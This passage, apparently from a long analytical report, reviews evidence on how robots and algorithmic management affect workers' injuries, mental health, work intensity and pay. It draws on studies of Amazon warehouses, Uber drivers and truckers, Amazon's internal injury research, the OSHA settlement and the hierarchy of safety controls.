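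The difference in tasks is a better reason to expect different results. Factory robots typically weld, paint, assemble and carry materials. When a robot takes over from a welder, the welder no longer risks a burn from that task. A goods-to-person system takes over the walking and leaves people to reach and lift at a faster pace. The factory evidence is good reason to think that robots prevent injuries when they take over the dangerous task, but it has little bearing on machines that make someone repeat the remaining task more often.

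### Harm to people who may never have worked with a robot

The same increase in exposure that reduced injuries in the US raised deaths from drug and alcohol abuse by 10.5 percent. It also added 0.56 days a month on which people described their mental health as poor, an increase of 14.9 percent. Suicides did not change significantly. The actual growth in robots between 2005 and 2011 implies increases of about 3 percent in drug and alcohol deaths and 4 percent in poor mental health days.

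Gihleb and colleagues attribute the harm to pressure in the labor market and fear of losing work. They also confirmed earlier findings that robots reduced wages and employment in the areas more exposed to them. The health figures cover everyone in an area, including people who had lost factory jobs or never held one. The workers whose injuries fell may therefore be different people from those whose mental health suffered. Comparing a factory's injury records from before and after it bought robots would show the drop in injuries but not the harm to mental health.

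This harm results from automation but not from working around it, because a laid-off machinist isn't adapting to the robot. It is still relevant to who bears the burden of automation, because it can fall on households and public health services that have no contract with the firm that bought the robot.

In Germany, which had more robots per worker than the US, Gihleb and colleagues followed 6,228 people between 1994 and 2016. They based each person's exposure to robots on the industry the person worked in at the start, so that later job changes wouldn't distort the comparison. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure reduced the chance of reporting a disability by 5 percent and the chance of having a highly physical job by 4 percent. They found no significant effect on psychological strain, job satisfaction or life satisfaction.

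Their explanation is that German workers mostly kept their jobs. They cite Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, who found that robots didn't cause disruptive job losses in Germany and that retrained manufacturing workers in more exposed industries were even less likely to become unemployed. Manufacturing still lost jobs relative to services, mainly because young people started their careers elsewhere. If job security protects mental health, part of the harm from robots depends on what employers and governments do with the workers whose tasks robots take over.

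The explanation is plausible, but the two countries' results aren't directly comparable. The American figures describe areas and include deaths, while the German figures describe individuals and don't. The German measure of psychological strain is based on a person's occupation, so it would miss a job that became more stressful without changing its title. Another study of similar German data, by Ana Abeliansky and Matthias Beulmann, did find that mental health declined as exposure to robots increased. Young people who never got a factory job may also have lost out, and a study that follows workers from 1994 onward would largely miss them.

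### More intense and more routine work

A job can become harder even as it becomes safer. In *Does robotization affect job quality?*, Antón, Fernández-Macías and Winter-Ebmer (2020) studied 80 regions in the 12 EU countries with the most robots per worker. They used working-conditions surveys from 1995, 2000 and 2005, with answers from 7,764 people in manufacturing, mining, utilities and construction. Their main instrumental variable was robot adoption in the same industries in South Korea.

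Robots made work more intense. One more robot per 1,000 workers worsened a region's work-intensity score by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, or 60 to 80 percent of a standard deviation. The score is based on questions about speed, deadlines and time pressure, and about what sets the pace of work, such as a machine, a production target or a boss. The effect was larger for speed and deadlines than for what set the pace. The share of workers reporting work-related stress rose by 9.2 percentage points, and the share reporting anxiety rose by 3.2 points.

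Physical conditions, such as noise, fumes, heavy loads and tiring positions, did not change significantly, nor did workers' skills or their freedom to decide how to do the job. Work intensity did not rise in services and agriculture, which had few robots, so a general speeding-up of work across Europe is unlikely to explain the result.

Antón and colleagues found no effect on any of these measures between 2005 and 2015. Firms may have finished reorganizing work around robots by then, or they may have used productivity gains to improve conditions. The later result is also less reliable, because the financial crisis hit some regions much harder than others and because robot numbers varied less, which weakened the instrument. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every new robot intensifies work.

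Nikolova, Lepinteur and Cnossen (2023), in *Just Another Cog in the Machine?*, looked at the tasks that remain after robots arrive. A robot might take over the dull parts of a job and leave people more time to solve problems and talk with others. In one hospital they cite, a drug-dispensing machine gave pharmacists more time with patients. Or a robot might take over most of a job and leave people to do the parts it can't and keep up with it. They call this the Polanyi effect, after the idea that people know how to do more than they can explain.

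They tested these possibilities with survey answers from 16,862 workers in 20 European countries in 2010 and 2015. Doubling robotization, which they measured as the recent increase in robots per worker, made tasks 6 percent more routine. It also reduced problem-solving and other abstract tasks by 5 percent and contact with people by 7 percent. These percentages are changes in index scores, not in time spent on tasks. All seven parts of the routine index moved the same way, including monotony, repetitive arm movements and having a machine set the pace.

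The work also became less physically demanding, which seems to conflict with Antón and colleagues' finding that physical conditions didn't change. However, Nikolova and colleagues count painful positions and heavy loads as physical work and repetitive arm movements as routine work, while Antón and colleagues combine all three in one measure. If robots reduce lifting and increase repetition, that measure could stay flat while the type of strain changes. This would fit the warehouse evidence that workers welcomed shorter walks but strained themselves more often in busy weeks.

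Nikolova and colleagues mention warehouses as an example of the Polanyi effect, but their data come almost entirely from manufacturing and other industrial sectors. They interviewed different people in each year, so they can't rule out that workers who prefer routine tasks moved into robotized industries. The sample excludes people who had lost their jobs.

Software that sets the pace of work is much more widespread than robots. For *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the US, 90 percent said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. The definition is broad and includes simple scheduling software, but more than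 three-quarters of US managers reported at least ten of the 15 kinds of tool on the survey's list.

Among managers who used the tools, 27 percent thought they gave workers' physical and mental health too little protection, and 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. These managers have some reason to defend the software, and 60 percent of managers said it improved their own decisions. They may also miss problems that only the workers see. Almost two-thirds of firms said they consulted workers or their representatives, but it is unclear whether the workers could change anything.

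### Whether pay makes up for it

The studies of industrial robots give little sign that workers receive a compensating wage differential for harder work. Antón and colleagues had no suitable wage data, but they cite research that found robots didn't raise wages in industry in six EU countries between 1995 and 2007. Nikolova and colleagues found that people with more routine or physical tasks earned less, even after adjusting for occupation, industry and education.

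Comparisons between workers tend to understate the extra pay people receive for bad conditions, because people with scarce skills can get both better pay and better conditions. Someone with few options might earn $17 an hour in a dull job and $16 in a pleasant one. The dull job pays that person an extra dollar an hour, but they still look badly paid next to a skilled colleague.

Kowalski, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *At the Mercy of the Market?*, looked for extra pay within warehousing. In summer 2022 they surveyed 401 hourly workers, with the sample weighted to match the US warehouse workforce, and compared e-commerce warehouses, which ship to households, with warehouses that supply stores, factories and other businesses. They then recruited 1,453 Amazon workers and 444 Walmart workers through Facebook advertisements.

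Across the warehouse industry, 56 percent of workers said their job required very fast work, and 33 percent said it was usually or always hard to take a bathroom break. E-commerce workers reported more pressure, more danger and worse well-being than workers at other warehouses. Among e-commerce workers, 26 percent said safety did not remain a priority when work was behind schedule, compared with 16 percent at other warehouses. Pay did not differ significantly between the two groups.

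The survey covered 401 people, so it could have missed a small premium. If we assume wages vary by about $5 an hour around the average, it could easily have missed a difference of $1 an hour. That is about $2,000 over a year of full-time work, which might satisfy some workers but not others.

Alternatively, warehouses may pay a premium for hard work in general but not for the extra hardship at the worst sites. The average wage was $19.64 an hour, slightly more than workers with similar education would usually earn in stores or restaurants. Shavell's model predicts the same premium at every site when applicants know only how hard warehouses are on average. The survey is consistent with this explanation, but also with extra pay for night shifts or remote locations.

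The company surveys allow more comparisons:

| Comparison | Working conditions | Hourly pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E-commerce and other warehouses, whole industry | More pressure and danger in e-commerce | No significant difference |
| Amazon's e-commerce and other warehouses | Worse in e-commerce on every measure | Lower in e-commerce |
| Walmart's e-commerce and other warehouses | Mostly similar, with fewer injuries in e-commerce | No significant difference |
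| E-commerce warehouses at Amazon and Walmart | More injuries and worse well-being at Amazon | Lower at Amazon |
| Other warehouses at Amazon and Walmart | Worse at Walmart on most measures | Higher at Walmart |

Harder work came with higher pay only in the last comparison, where Walmart's store-serving warehouses had worse conditions than Amazon's equivalents and paid more. The higher pay could be a compensating differential, but half of Walmart's respondents had worked there at least three years, compared with a quarter of Amazon's. Pay usually rises with length of service, and Kowalski and colleagues didn't adjust for length of service.

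Workers in Amazon's e-commerce warehouses faced harder conditions and earned less than those in its other kind of warehouse. Pressure and other job demands statistically accounted for 89 percent of the gap in injuries between the two and 96 percent of the gap in well-being. These percentages rely on workers' own descriptions of both the job and its effects. Someone already exhausted or in pain may describe the same target as more demanding, so the true contribution of job demands could be smaller.

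These surveys classify warehouses by where the goods go, so none of them compares sites with and without robots. A sorting center counts as a non-e-commerce site, which means a building like the one in Denver, with its hundreds of robots, would fall in the group that did better in the Amazon comparison. Sorting centers and delivery stations also have to meet the delivery times Amazon promises online customers. Fast delivery alone therefore can't explain why the company's fulfillment centers are worse. The kind of work in each building and the way managers enforce its pace must matter too.

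### What the Walmart comparison suggests

Kowalski and colleagues conclude that e-commerce does not force companies to push online-order workers harder than their other workers. They attribute Amazon's conditions to its choice to compete on speed, whereas Walmart has focused on low prices. Cornell University's *Fast deliveries worsen conditions for e-commerce warehouse workers* (2026) also concludes from the study that Amazon's lower job quality is not inevitable.

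The evidence for this is suggestive. Only 13 percent of the Walmart respondents, or about 58 people, worked in e-commerce warehouses, so the survey could easily have missed a difference between those sites and the others. People who answer a Facebook advertisement about their job may also be unusually unhappy with it, although that would affect the results for both companies. Walmart's results were not good either. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that each company puts the most pressure on the workers closest to its main business, which is filling online orders at Amazon and supplying stores at Walmart.

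Even so, the contrast weakens the argument that customers' demands leave managers no alternative. Walmart's online customers also expect prompt delivery, and its e-commerce workers reported fewer injuries than Amazon's. If Amazon slowed the pace at its fulfillment centers, it would have to employ more people, deliver later or accept less profit. The burden would then fall on the company and its customers instead of on workers who currently receive no extra pay for the pressure.

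### Pay that covers only part of the work

Warehouse workers on an hourly wage are paid for the time they spend waiting for a pod, but drivers often earn only for the miles or trips they complete. Any automated system that takes up those drivers' time therefore also reduces their income.

In December 2017, the US federal government began requiring nearly all semi-trucks to carry electronic logging devices, which record working hours and are much harder to falsify than paper logbooks. Officials expected the rule to prevent 1,844 crashes a year by reducing driver fatigue. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this using data from four million roadside inspections and federal crash records, according to the University of Arkansas's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. They compared small carriers with eight large ones that had installed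 the devices years earlier.

Companies with a single truck had 43 percent fewer violations of working-hour limits but 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small carriers didn't fall, and Heavy Duty Trucking reports that they rose by 9 percent for carriers with 2 to 20 trucks.

Pay is a likely explanation. Most long-distance drivers are paid by how much they haul, as EHS Today's *Has technology made highways any safer?* points out, so a strict limit on hours reduces the income of anyone who used to exceed it. Suppose a driver covered 660 miles in 12 hours, averaging 55 miles an hour. If the device limits the driver to 11 hours, covering the same distance requires an average of 60. The driver keeps the income by going faster, and other people on the road bear part of the added risk.

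Steve Bryan, the head of the data firm Vigillo, disputes that speeding increased. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he describes a dramatic fall in speeding violations after strict enforcement began in April 2018. Bryan compared the whole industry over the eight months before and after that date, so his figures include large carriers that already had the devices, and the two periods cover different seasons. The comparison with a control group is better evidence about small carriers, but speeding may have fallen across the industry while small carriers improved less than the rest.

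Uber drivers face a similar problem with waiting. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers got their records from Uber under data protection law and volunteered them for the study. Uber pays drivers from the moment they set off to collect a passenger until the end of the trip. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a broader definition of working time that includes waiting for a request with the app on, but Uber still doesn't pay for that time.

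Uber can therefore shorten passengers' waits by having more drivers available, without paying more for the drivers' time. In the accommodation formula, C_W rises while C_F stays at zero. Suppose a driver earns £24 per hour of paid time and spends 40 minutes of each hour on paid work. The real hourly rate is £16. If paid work falls to 36 minutes an hour, the real rate drops to £14.40, although the official rate hasn't changed.

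In early 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London. Until then it had kept a fixed share of each fare, first 20 percent and later 25 percent. Under the new system, software sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Binns and colleagues found that in the following year drivers spent more time waiting and their average hourly pay fell in real terms, even counting only the time Uber pays for. Uber's median share of the fare rose, and on some trips it took 50 percent. Passengers paid more, and a small number of drivers earned more per hour, but most earned less.

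The 258 drivers may not be typical, since they came through an organization that campaigns for gig workers. The study also compares the same market before and after the change, so more drivers or lower demand could explain some of the extra waiting. Uber said that very high shares on single trips disappear when averaged over a week, and that its overall share had been stable for years. The trip records contradict this for the drivers in the study.

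Dynamic pricing also made pay harder to predict. Drivers could no longer estimate a trip's pay from past trips of similar length at a similar time of day. The app doesn't show what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids drivers to ask. Since December 2024, Uber has given drivers a weekly average of its share but no figures for individual trips. Drivers therefore have less of the information they need to judge whether the pay makes up for the time spent waiting.

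## Company documents and official inquiries

Uber has pay figures that its drivers lack. An Amazon picker can feel that the pace of work hurts, but doesn't have the company's data on thousands of injuries to compare it with. Internal documents can show what a firm knew about a harm when it decided whether to act.

The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (December 2024) contains the most complete collection of material on Amazon. The committee's majority staff, who published the report under chairman Bernie Sanders, spent eighteen months interviewing 135 workers and gathering more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from them. Amazon supplied 285 documents, of which nearly half were training materials for first-aid staff and only eight concerned the company's studies of speed and injury. The committee knew to ask for those eight because an Amazon employee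 had testified about the studies in a Washington state case.

### Project Soteria

In the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Amazon's injury rate fell 40 percent below its 2019 level. The company set up a research team, Project Soteria, to find out why. The team analyzed data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible causes. Demand at the site, the number of items a worker processed per hour and the total weight lifted had some of the strongest links to injury.

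The team also credited two of Amazon's temporary pandemic policies with reducing injuries: a pause on automatic write-ups for the slowest workers and unlimited unpaid time off for everyone. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. The injury could also have come first, since someone with a sore back may slow down, get a write-up and report the injury later. The pause on write-ups is better evidence because it applied to everyone, but many other things changed in the same weeks.

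Each additional 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15 percent lower chance of reporting an injury. The team also warned that cutting unpaid leave from 40 hours to 26 would raise injury reports by 25 percent, though at the first rate, losing those 14 hours would raise them by only about 16 percent. When the leave is unpaid, workers pay for the prevention, because someone who rests a sore shoulder at home loses a day's wages while the firm avoids an injury.

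The team asked Amazon's leaders to keep the pause on write-ups while it continued its research, and to test more flexible leave at a few sites. The leaders refused both requests. According to the team's August 2020 report, they wanted proposals that would reduce injuries without slowing the work or delaying deliveries.

The team then took on a different problem, which it called the "injury-productivity trade-off." In symbols, it set out to

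maximize r, subject to p(r, z) ≤ p_max

where r is the hourly rate, z stands for policies such as staffing and leave, p is the likelihood of injury, and p_max is the highest acceptable likelihood. For pickers at robotic centers, the team calculated that the rate could rise from 282 items an hour to 341 without more injuries. Amazon would have to fill every position, increase unpaid leave more than sevenfold and issue far more write-ups. The last condition is hard to square with the team's own finding about write-ups, and the committee saw no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan. But the formula shows how the goal had changed. If p_max stays at the current level, any measure that makes the work safer also allows a faster pace, and workers end up with the same risk as before.

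Amazon made one change in line with the team's advice. When it brought back automatic write-ups in October 2020, it applied them to the slowest 3 percent of workers instead of the slowest 5 percent, and only to those working at less than half the expected rate. It later returned to 5 percent.

### Slowing the robots

Between April and June 2021, the Soteria team tried moving pickers at one Washington warehouse to another job for at least a quarter of their shift. Musculoskeletal disorders (strain injuries to muscles, tendons, joints or nerves) fell by half. The average picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 items an hour, then rose above its starting level. A single warehouse has few injuries in three months, so the drop in injuries may be partly due to chance. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some job rotation, but the committee found no sign that it made this program permanent.

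Another proposal would have changed the robots' schedule. Pods often arrive at a station back to back, and the team suggested a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new one. If a worker picks 300 items an hour and takes three from each pod, a 10-second gap would reduce the rate to about 235 items an hour, and a 15-second gap to about 212. Programming the gap might cost little, but Amazon would have to hire more pickers or ship fewer items.

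In 2022 Amazon's head of workplace health and safety asked Core AI, a separate team of economists, engineers and scientists, to examine Soteria's work. Core AI disputed that speed caused injuries. It found that people who averaged 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of people who averaged 100. It suggested that slower workers might have more "frailty," meaning an intrinsic likelihood of injury.

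This comparison can't show whether the same person gets hurt more often at a higher speed. Fit runners may be both faster and less injury-prone, but any runner can still get hurt by speeding up. Core AI acknowledged that it couldn't follow individuals over time, so some of the slow workers may have slowed down because they were already in pain. It also acknowledged that it had no data on the targets workers faced.

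A trial of the pod gap could have avoided these problems by introducing the gap at only some stations. Amazon halted the planned trial on Core AI's recommendation. It instead tested holding short safety meetings for new workers every two weeks rather than every four, and concluded that this reduced musculoskeletal disorders. The meetings, which include videos about lifting, stretching and healthy eating, are meant to change workers' habits, whereas the gap would have changed how fast the robots supplied the work.

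A third internal team reported in 2022 that injuries and productivity were strongly correlated at Amazon's robotic centers, but weakly correlated or uncorrelated at several other kinds of site. An Amazon witness called the analysis unreliable because it ignored factors such as how long people had worked there. But the team's result fits Burtch and colleagues' finding that strains rose most at robotic centers when orders surged.

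### A limit on repetitions

Around 2021 another Amazon team, Project Elderwand, estimated how many items a picker at a robotic center could handle before lower-back strain became excessive. It put the upper limit at 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 a shift, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000. Several pickers told the committee that Amazon expected 350 items an hour.

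The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 percent. The limit would also reduce picks by 19.1 percent, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to repetitions. But the team also found that every additional 100 items raises the risk of injury by 0.7 to 0.9 percent, which implies that removing 458 items would lower the risk by only 3 or 4 percent. If the smaller estimate is right, Amazon would give up almost a fifth of each picker's output for a small gain in safety, and rotating people between jobs might achieve more.

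To enforce the limit, the team proposed that the workstation stop assigning items and display a break whenever someone worked too fast. Amazon ran a preliminary trial to check whether this would disrupt operations, with too few people to measure any effect on injuries, and then dropped the idea.

Amazon has since said the trial showed that the intervention didn't work. An Amazon witness in the Washington case gave a narrower explanation, that the software couldn't enforce the limit. A trial that never held anyone to the limit can't show whether the limit prevents injuries. The committee pointed out that Amazon could also have tried lowering the rates it expected of pickers.

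### Amazon's rebuttal

Amazon called the Senate report selective and outdated. It said it had never used the Soteria study and that its own economists had found the study flawed. It also pointed to the Washington state case, in which regulators had accused the company of willfully exposing workers to ergonomic hazards. After six weeks of testimony, a judge threw out the citations and ruled that the state had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous. By December 2024, according to Amazon, the decision had survived an appeal.

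The ruling is the best evidence on Amazon's side, because both parties could question witnesses and the judge heard criticism of the Soteria study. But it found only that the state had not proved the pace hazardous, which does not show that the pace is safe.

Doubts about Soteria's methods also don't explain the original decision. Amazon's leaders rejected the first recommendations in 2020, almost two years before Core AI began its review, and the recorded reason was productivity. They may have been right to distrust the study, but the documents don't show that they distrusted it at the time.

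Amazon also argued that if speed caused injuries, injury rates should have risen over the previous five years, because deliveries got faster. The rates fell. Amazon attributed the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers and removing steps along the way. If that is right, delivery times are a poor measure of how fast pickers have to work, and the trend doesn't show whether a faster picking rate causes injuries.

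Amazon said it bases its expectations on what each site's workers are achieving, so most people can meet them. This protects workers from arbitrary targets. It also means that workers who speed up to stay out of the slowest 5 percent can raise the expectation for everyone, including themselves.

### The settlement with the safety regulator

In the same month as the Senate report, Amazon settled ten ergonomics cases with OSHA that had been due to go to trial, according to the US Department of Labor. Under the *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2024), OSHA withdrew its citations at nine warehouses and kept one, for a dock in Waukegan, Illinois, where people sort televisions. Amazon accepted that citation, and OSHA raised the penalty for it from $15,625 to $145,000, about 85 percent of the $169,644 in original penalties for all ten sites.

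The surviving citation faults Amazon for not doing enough to implement its own policies on team lifting, using pallet jacks, and sliding heavy items instead of carrying them. These policies still rely on workers to handle the televisions safely.

The company-wide duties apply to nine types of Amazon site, including robotic fulfillment centers, in places where OSHA enforces the law itself. Each site needs someone trained to manage ergonomic risks. Amazon must assess those risks within 90 days of opening a site, then update the assessment every year and whenever a change to a job increases the risk. It must train new workers, maintain ways for them to raise concerns, and make known, feasible improvements "where appropriate." Its managers must also meet with OSHA twice a year to discuss injury trends and pilot projects.

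Many of the duties begin with the words "continue to," so Amazon was largely promising to maintain a program it already had. The company-wide duties set no limit on pace or repetitions. But the committee noted that when OSHA cited several of these warehouses, it listed fewer repetitions or more rest breaks among the feasible remedies. By settling, OSHA gained duties at far more sites than it had cited, but gave up the chance to have a court order those remedies.

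The agreement also lists improvements Amazon had made, such as software that directs people to stow and pick items between mid-thigh and shoulder height. Amazon estimates that this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by 5 percent and on the shoulder by 7 percent. This is the kind of proposal its leaders had asked for in 2020, since it eases strain without obviously slowing the work. If the estimate is correct, the benefit is real but modest, and a faster picking rate could cancel it out.

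The two-year agreement expires in December 2026 unless the parties have extended it. Either side could end it early after the first year.

### Software that reassigns staff

Business Insider reported in June and July 2026 that Amazon was testing software to decide where people work within a warehouse. One program, Full Facility Load Balancing, checks staffing about every three minutes and flags people to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). A second calculates staffing plans, and a third records when support staff check in. AutoFlow changed its recommendations every 15 minutes at Kent in 2019.

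Internal Amazon documents projected that the load-balancing program could save nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 per hour, and the hours are equivalent to roughly 3,500 full-time jobs. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

Managers kept working around the software. According to IT Home, a Chinese technology site that summarized the July report, Amazon acknowledged in an internal document that some warehouses had too many staff, hid hours by altering time records, or exploited loopholes in the system. Some managers wanted to keep people in their own areas to protect output. Others complained that the software reacted too strongly to brief drops in volume, took people away from urgent work and stopped managers from reassigning idle staff. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*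 describes managers who thought the warehouse changed too quickly for the algorithm to keep up.

Amazon's planners concluded that advice alone was not enough, because old habits and manual changes would undermine even a good model. One document described enforcement as the ultimate goal for 2026, and the measures of success included fewer interventions by managers. The planners intended to gradually limit how far managers could depart from the software's recommendations. They also argued, reasonably, that they couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy unless people followed it.

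Amazon told Business Insider that the story's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the technology at a small number of US warehouses, that managers still made the final decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document and a message channel with only a few managers. That reply is compatible with the documents, because a company can let managers decide during a pilot and still plan to restrict them later.

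An exchange during the first test of enforcement supports both accounts. A warehouse manager asked for someone to turn the enforcement off immediately and promised to explain later, and a product manager agreed within minutes to suspend it. The software had overridden managers' decisions for a time, and Amazon relented when one objected. The quick response also shows an advantage of having the developer and the warehouse in the same company. The airport janitors who worked with Northfield's robots had no comparable way to get a quick change.

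### The cost of removing local discretion

A manager who keeps two extra people in an area is preparing for a sudden rush, and the firm pays for this in wages. Suppose ten packers each handle 100 parcels an hour. Volume dips to 800 an hour, so the software moves two of them elsewhere. Then volume returns to 1,000, and the two packers take 15 minutes to come back. During those 15 minutes, the remaining eight have to work 25 percent faster or leave 50 parcels waiting.

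The firm has saved some wages, and either the packers or the customers have had to deal with the error. In the earlier formula, C_F falls and C_W may rise. Some of the 7 million hours would be real waste, such as people standing idle while colleagues nearby struggle, but others would be spare capacity that prevents a rush when the forecast is wrong. The projected wage savings include both and leave out any extra strain on the remaining workers.

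Enforcement could also spread the burden less evenly. One manager asked whether the algorithm took into account that a 6-foot-3, 250-pound man could catch up on work much better than a 67-year-old woman weighing less than 100 pounds. If the software counts each of them as one worker, it may send her to a job that would strain her much more than him, which a manager who knows them both can avoid.

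Managers don't necessarily use their discretion to protect workers. Their reported complaints were mostly about output and backlogs. A manager who keeps spare staff may also leave another area short, and software that covers the whole building could relieve the workers there. Workers had no power to override the software or the manager, so enforcing the software's decisions removes a protection they had only when a manager's interests matched theirs.

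The greater risk is that enforcement hides the software's mistakes. When managers can override a bad recommendation, they lose little and leave a record that the developers can learn from. If they can't, floor workers may compensate by rushing, and the system will appear to have staffed the area correctly. Altered time records cause a similar problem. A site that hides hours appears to need fewer people than it does, and software that relies on those records may recommend too few next time. Amazon would therefore need to track pace and injuries during its tests as well as the number of overrides.

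The staffing programs were advisory at first, and Greenawalt also described Project Eluna as advisory. A description of how a tool works at launch is therefore weak evidence of how much freedom it will leave people later.

### A lawsuit over a chair

Labor Notes' *‘Delay, Deny, Discipline’ Is Amazon’s Real Pregnancy Policy, Workers Say* (2026) describes a lawsuit involving Willamina Barclay, who worked as a picker at Amazon's fulfillment center in Rochester, New York, and learned in March 2025 that she was pregnant. She had asked several times for a seat, extra breaks and a job without ladders, squatting or heavy lifting. According to the lawsuit, she felt lightheaded one day and pleaded for a seat, but a manager refused because she had no approved pregnancy accommodation. He allegedly added, "If I give you a chair, I have to give everybody else a chair."

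In employment law, an accommodation is a change the employer makes to suit the worker, such as adding a chair to a picker's station. Workers make the opposite kind of accommodation when they adapt to a machine, as a picker does by standing all shift at a station without a chair.

If the quotation is accurate, the manager thought other workers would want chairs too and treated this as a reason to refuse. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's formula for shared surroundings, a benefit to more people is a reason to make the change. The manager may have been considering only the cost of the chairs and any loss of speed. These are one side's allegations, and they don't establish what happened in Rochester or how often Amazon refuses such requests.

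### How the documents came to light

Almost all of this material reached the public through someone in a dispute with Amazon. The Senate staff found the injury studies through a state prosecution of the company's safety practices, and they never saw the internal messages about why leaders rejected the proposals. Business Insider's message records came from a channel Amazon had set up to collect criticism of the pilot, so they would naturally contain many complaints. Amazon could have corrected a misleading selection by releasing more, but it gave the committee only the studies the staff could already name.

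Another set of documents became public through a labor case in British Columbia. *Amazon's Organizing Map* (Press, 2026) describes a spreadsheet that gives warehouses a "Labor Continuity Score" from 100 to 900, where a lower score means a greater chance of union organizing. The spreadsheet also records workers' complaints at each site. At a warehouse in Rock Tavern, New York, these included shortages of harnesses, scanners and batteries. Amazon's managers evidently knew about some of the daily problems workers put up with, and the company was using that knowledge to assess the risk of a union. The spreadsheet can't show whether anyone also used it to order more equipment.

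Internal documents are much better than injury rates or interviews at showing what managers knew and what reasons they gave. They are poor evidence of whether Amazon is worse than its competitors, because nobody has published a similar collection from another large warehouse operator. A company that never studied the link between pace and injury would have no equivalent of the Soteria report for investigators to find, so it could look better than Amazon while knowing less about the harm to its workers.

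## Experiments and safety engineering on where a hazard can be removed

After Amazon halted its trial of a gap between pods, it tested more frequent safety meetings for new workers. Both measures might reduce strain injuries, but a meeting helps only if workers remember the advice and have time to follow it. Safety engineers rank measures partly by how much they depend on workers' effort. Their usual ranking, the hierarchy of controls, has five levels in *Hierarchy of Controls* by NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety.

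### The five levels

Elimination removes the hazard at its source, such as by changing a process so that nobody has to lift a heavy object. Substitution replaces the source with something safer, such as plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink in printing. The replacement may bring new risks, so NIOSH recommends comparing them with the old ones. A goods-to-person system replaces miles of walking with standing and reaching. At Amazon's robotic centers, strains rose disproportionately in the busiest weeks.

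Engineering controls keep a hazard from reaching people, with a barrier, ventilation or a change to the equipment. Administrative controls change how people work, and include training, job rotation, rest breaks and adjusted line speeds. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves or a hard hat, comes last.

A guard over a blade works even when the person beside it is tired. Administrative controls and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Gloves, for example, protect only people who wear them correctly every time.

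Engineering controls can cost more at first but tend to cost less to run, especially when they protect several people. A firm may still prefer a weaker measure, such as training. Suppose, with invented figures, that an adjustable workstation costs $6,000, lasts six years and serves two workers on different shifts. That is $500 per worker per year. Four hours of annual training in lifting technique, at $25 an hour, costs $100 per worker. If the workstation saves each worker $700 a year more in strain than the training does, it is worth the extra $400. But a firm that recovers only half of that benefit through lower wages gains $350, so it chooses the training.

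### Applying the hierarchy to a picking station

The side effect to control at a goods-to-person station is rapid, repetitive picking. At 300 items an hour, a picker handles one every 12 seconds. The developer, the deploying firm and the worker can each address this, but at different levels.

| Party | Possible change | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | A robotic arm that takes over the pick | Elimination, for the picks it completes |
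| Developer | A station that adjusts to the worker's height | Engineering |
| Developer | Software that keeps goods between thigh and shoulder height | Engineering |
| Developer | A gap between pods, or an enforced pause after a set number of picks | Administrative, but close to engineering if nobody on site can switch it off |
| Deploying firm | A lower quota | Administrative |
| Deploying firm | Job rotation and longer breaks | Administrative |
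| Deploying firm | More pickers for the same volume | Administrative |
| Worker | Better lifting technique, stretching | Administrative |
| Worker | Wearing gloves | Protective equipment |
| Worker | Reporting a problem or stopping work | Not a control unless it stops the exposure or leads someone to change the job |

Even eliminating one hazard can make another worse. When Amazon's Vulcan arm takes an item from a top bin, the picker doesn't have to climb a ladder. If Amazon then fills the saved time with more items from the middle bins, the picker repeats the same motions more often.

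The gap between pods is the hardest measure to classify. NIOSH lists line speeds and rest breaks as administrative controls, and a gap that a site manager can change before a busy weekend fits that category. A gap that the developer builds into the queueing software has several features that NIOSH associates with the most effective engineering controls. It is part of the original design, needs almost no action from the worker, and can be hard for people on site to alter. But those controls also shouldn't interfere with the work, and the gap is meant to slow the work.

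People disagree about how much of the pace comes from the robots. Leif Jentoft, a co-founder of RightHand Robotics, which makes picking arms, told Supply Chain Dive around 2020 that managers set performance targets in any warehouse, with or without robots. He argued that if people feed a robot too slowly, it works below its potential, whereas goods on a conveyor keep coming. This is a fair description of a pod, which waits for the picker. Amazon's experience in 2020, when it suspended discipline for slow work but kept the robots running, also suggests that targets matter a great deal.

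But the equipment determines how high a target can go, and vendors use this to sell it. Geek+, which makes warehouse robots, said its customers could go from 300 picks an hour to 700. If one person made all 700, they would have about five seconds for each item and would handle 6,300 items in nine working hours. Amazon's Project Elderwand had put the safe limit at 1,940. A manager could leave the extra capacity unused, but would then struggle to justify buying the equipment.

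### What is left to the worker

Workers can't redesign the station, so they mostly change how they use their bodies. A picker can bend at the knees, stretch before a shift or wear gloves, and must keep doing so for as long as the hazard remains. These are the weakest kinds of control, and they make up much of the accommodation in warehouses.

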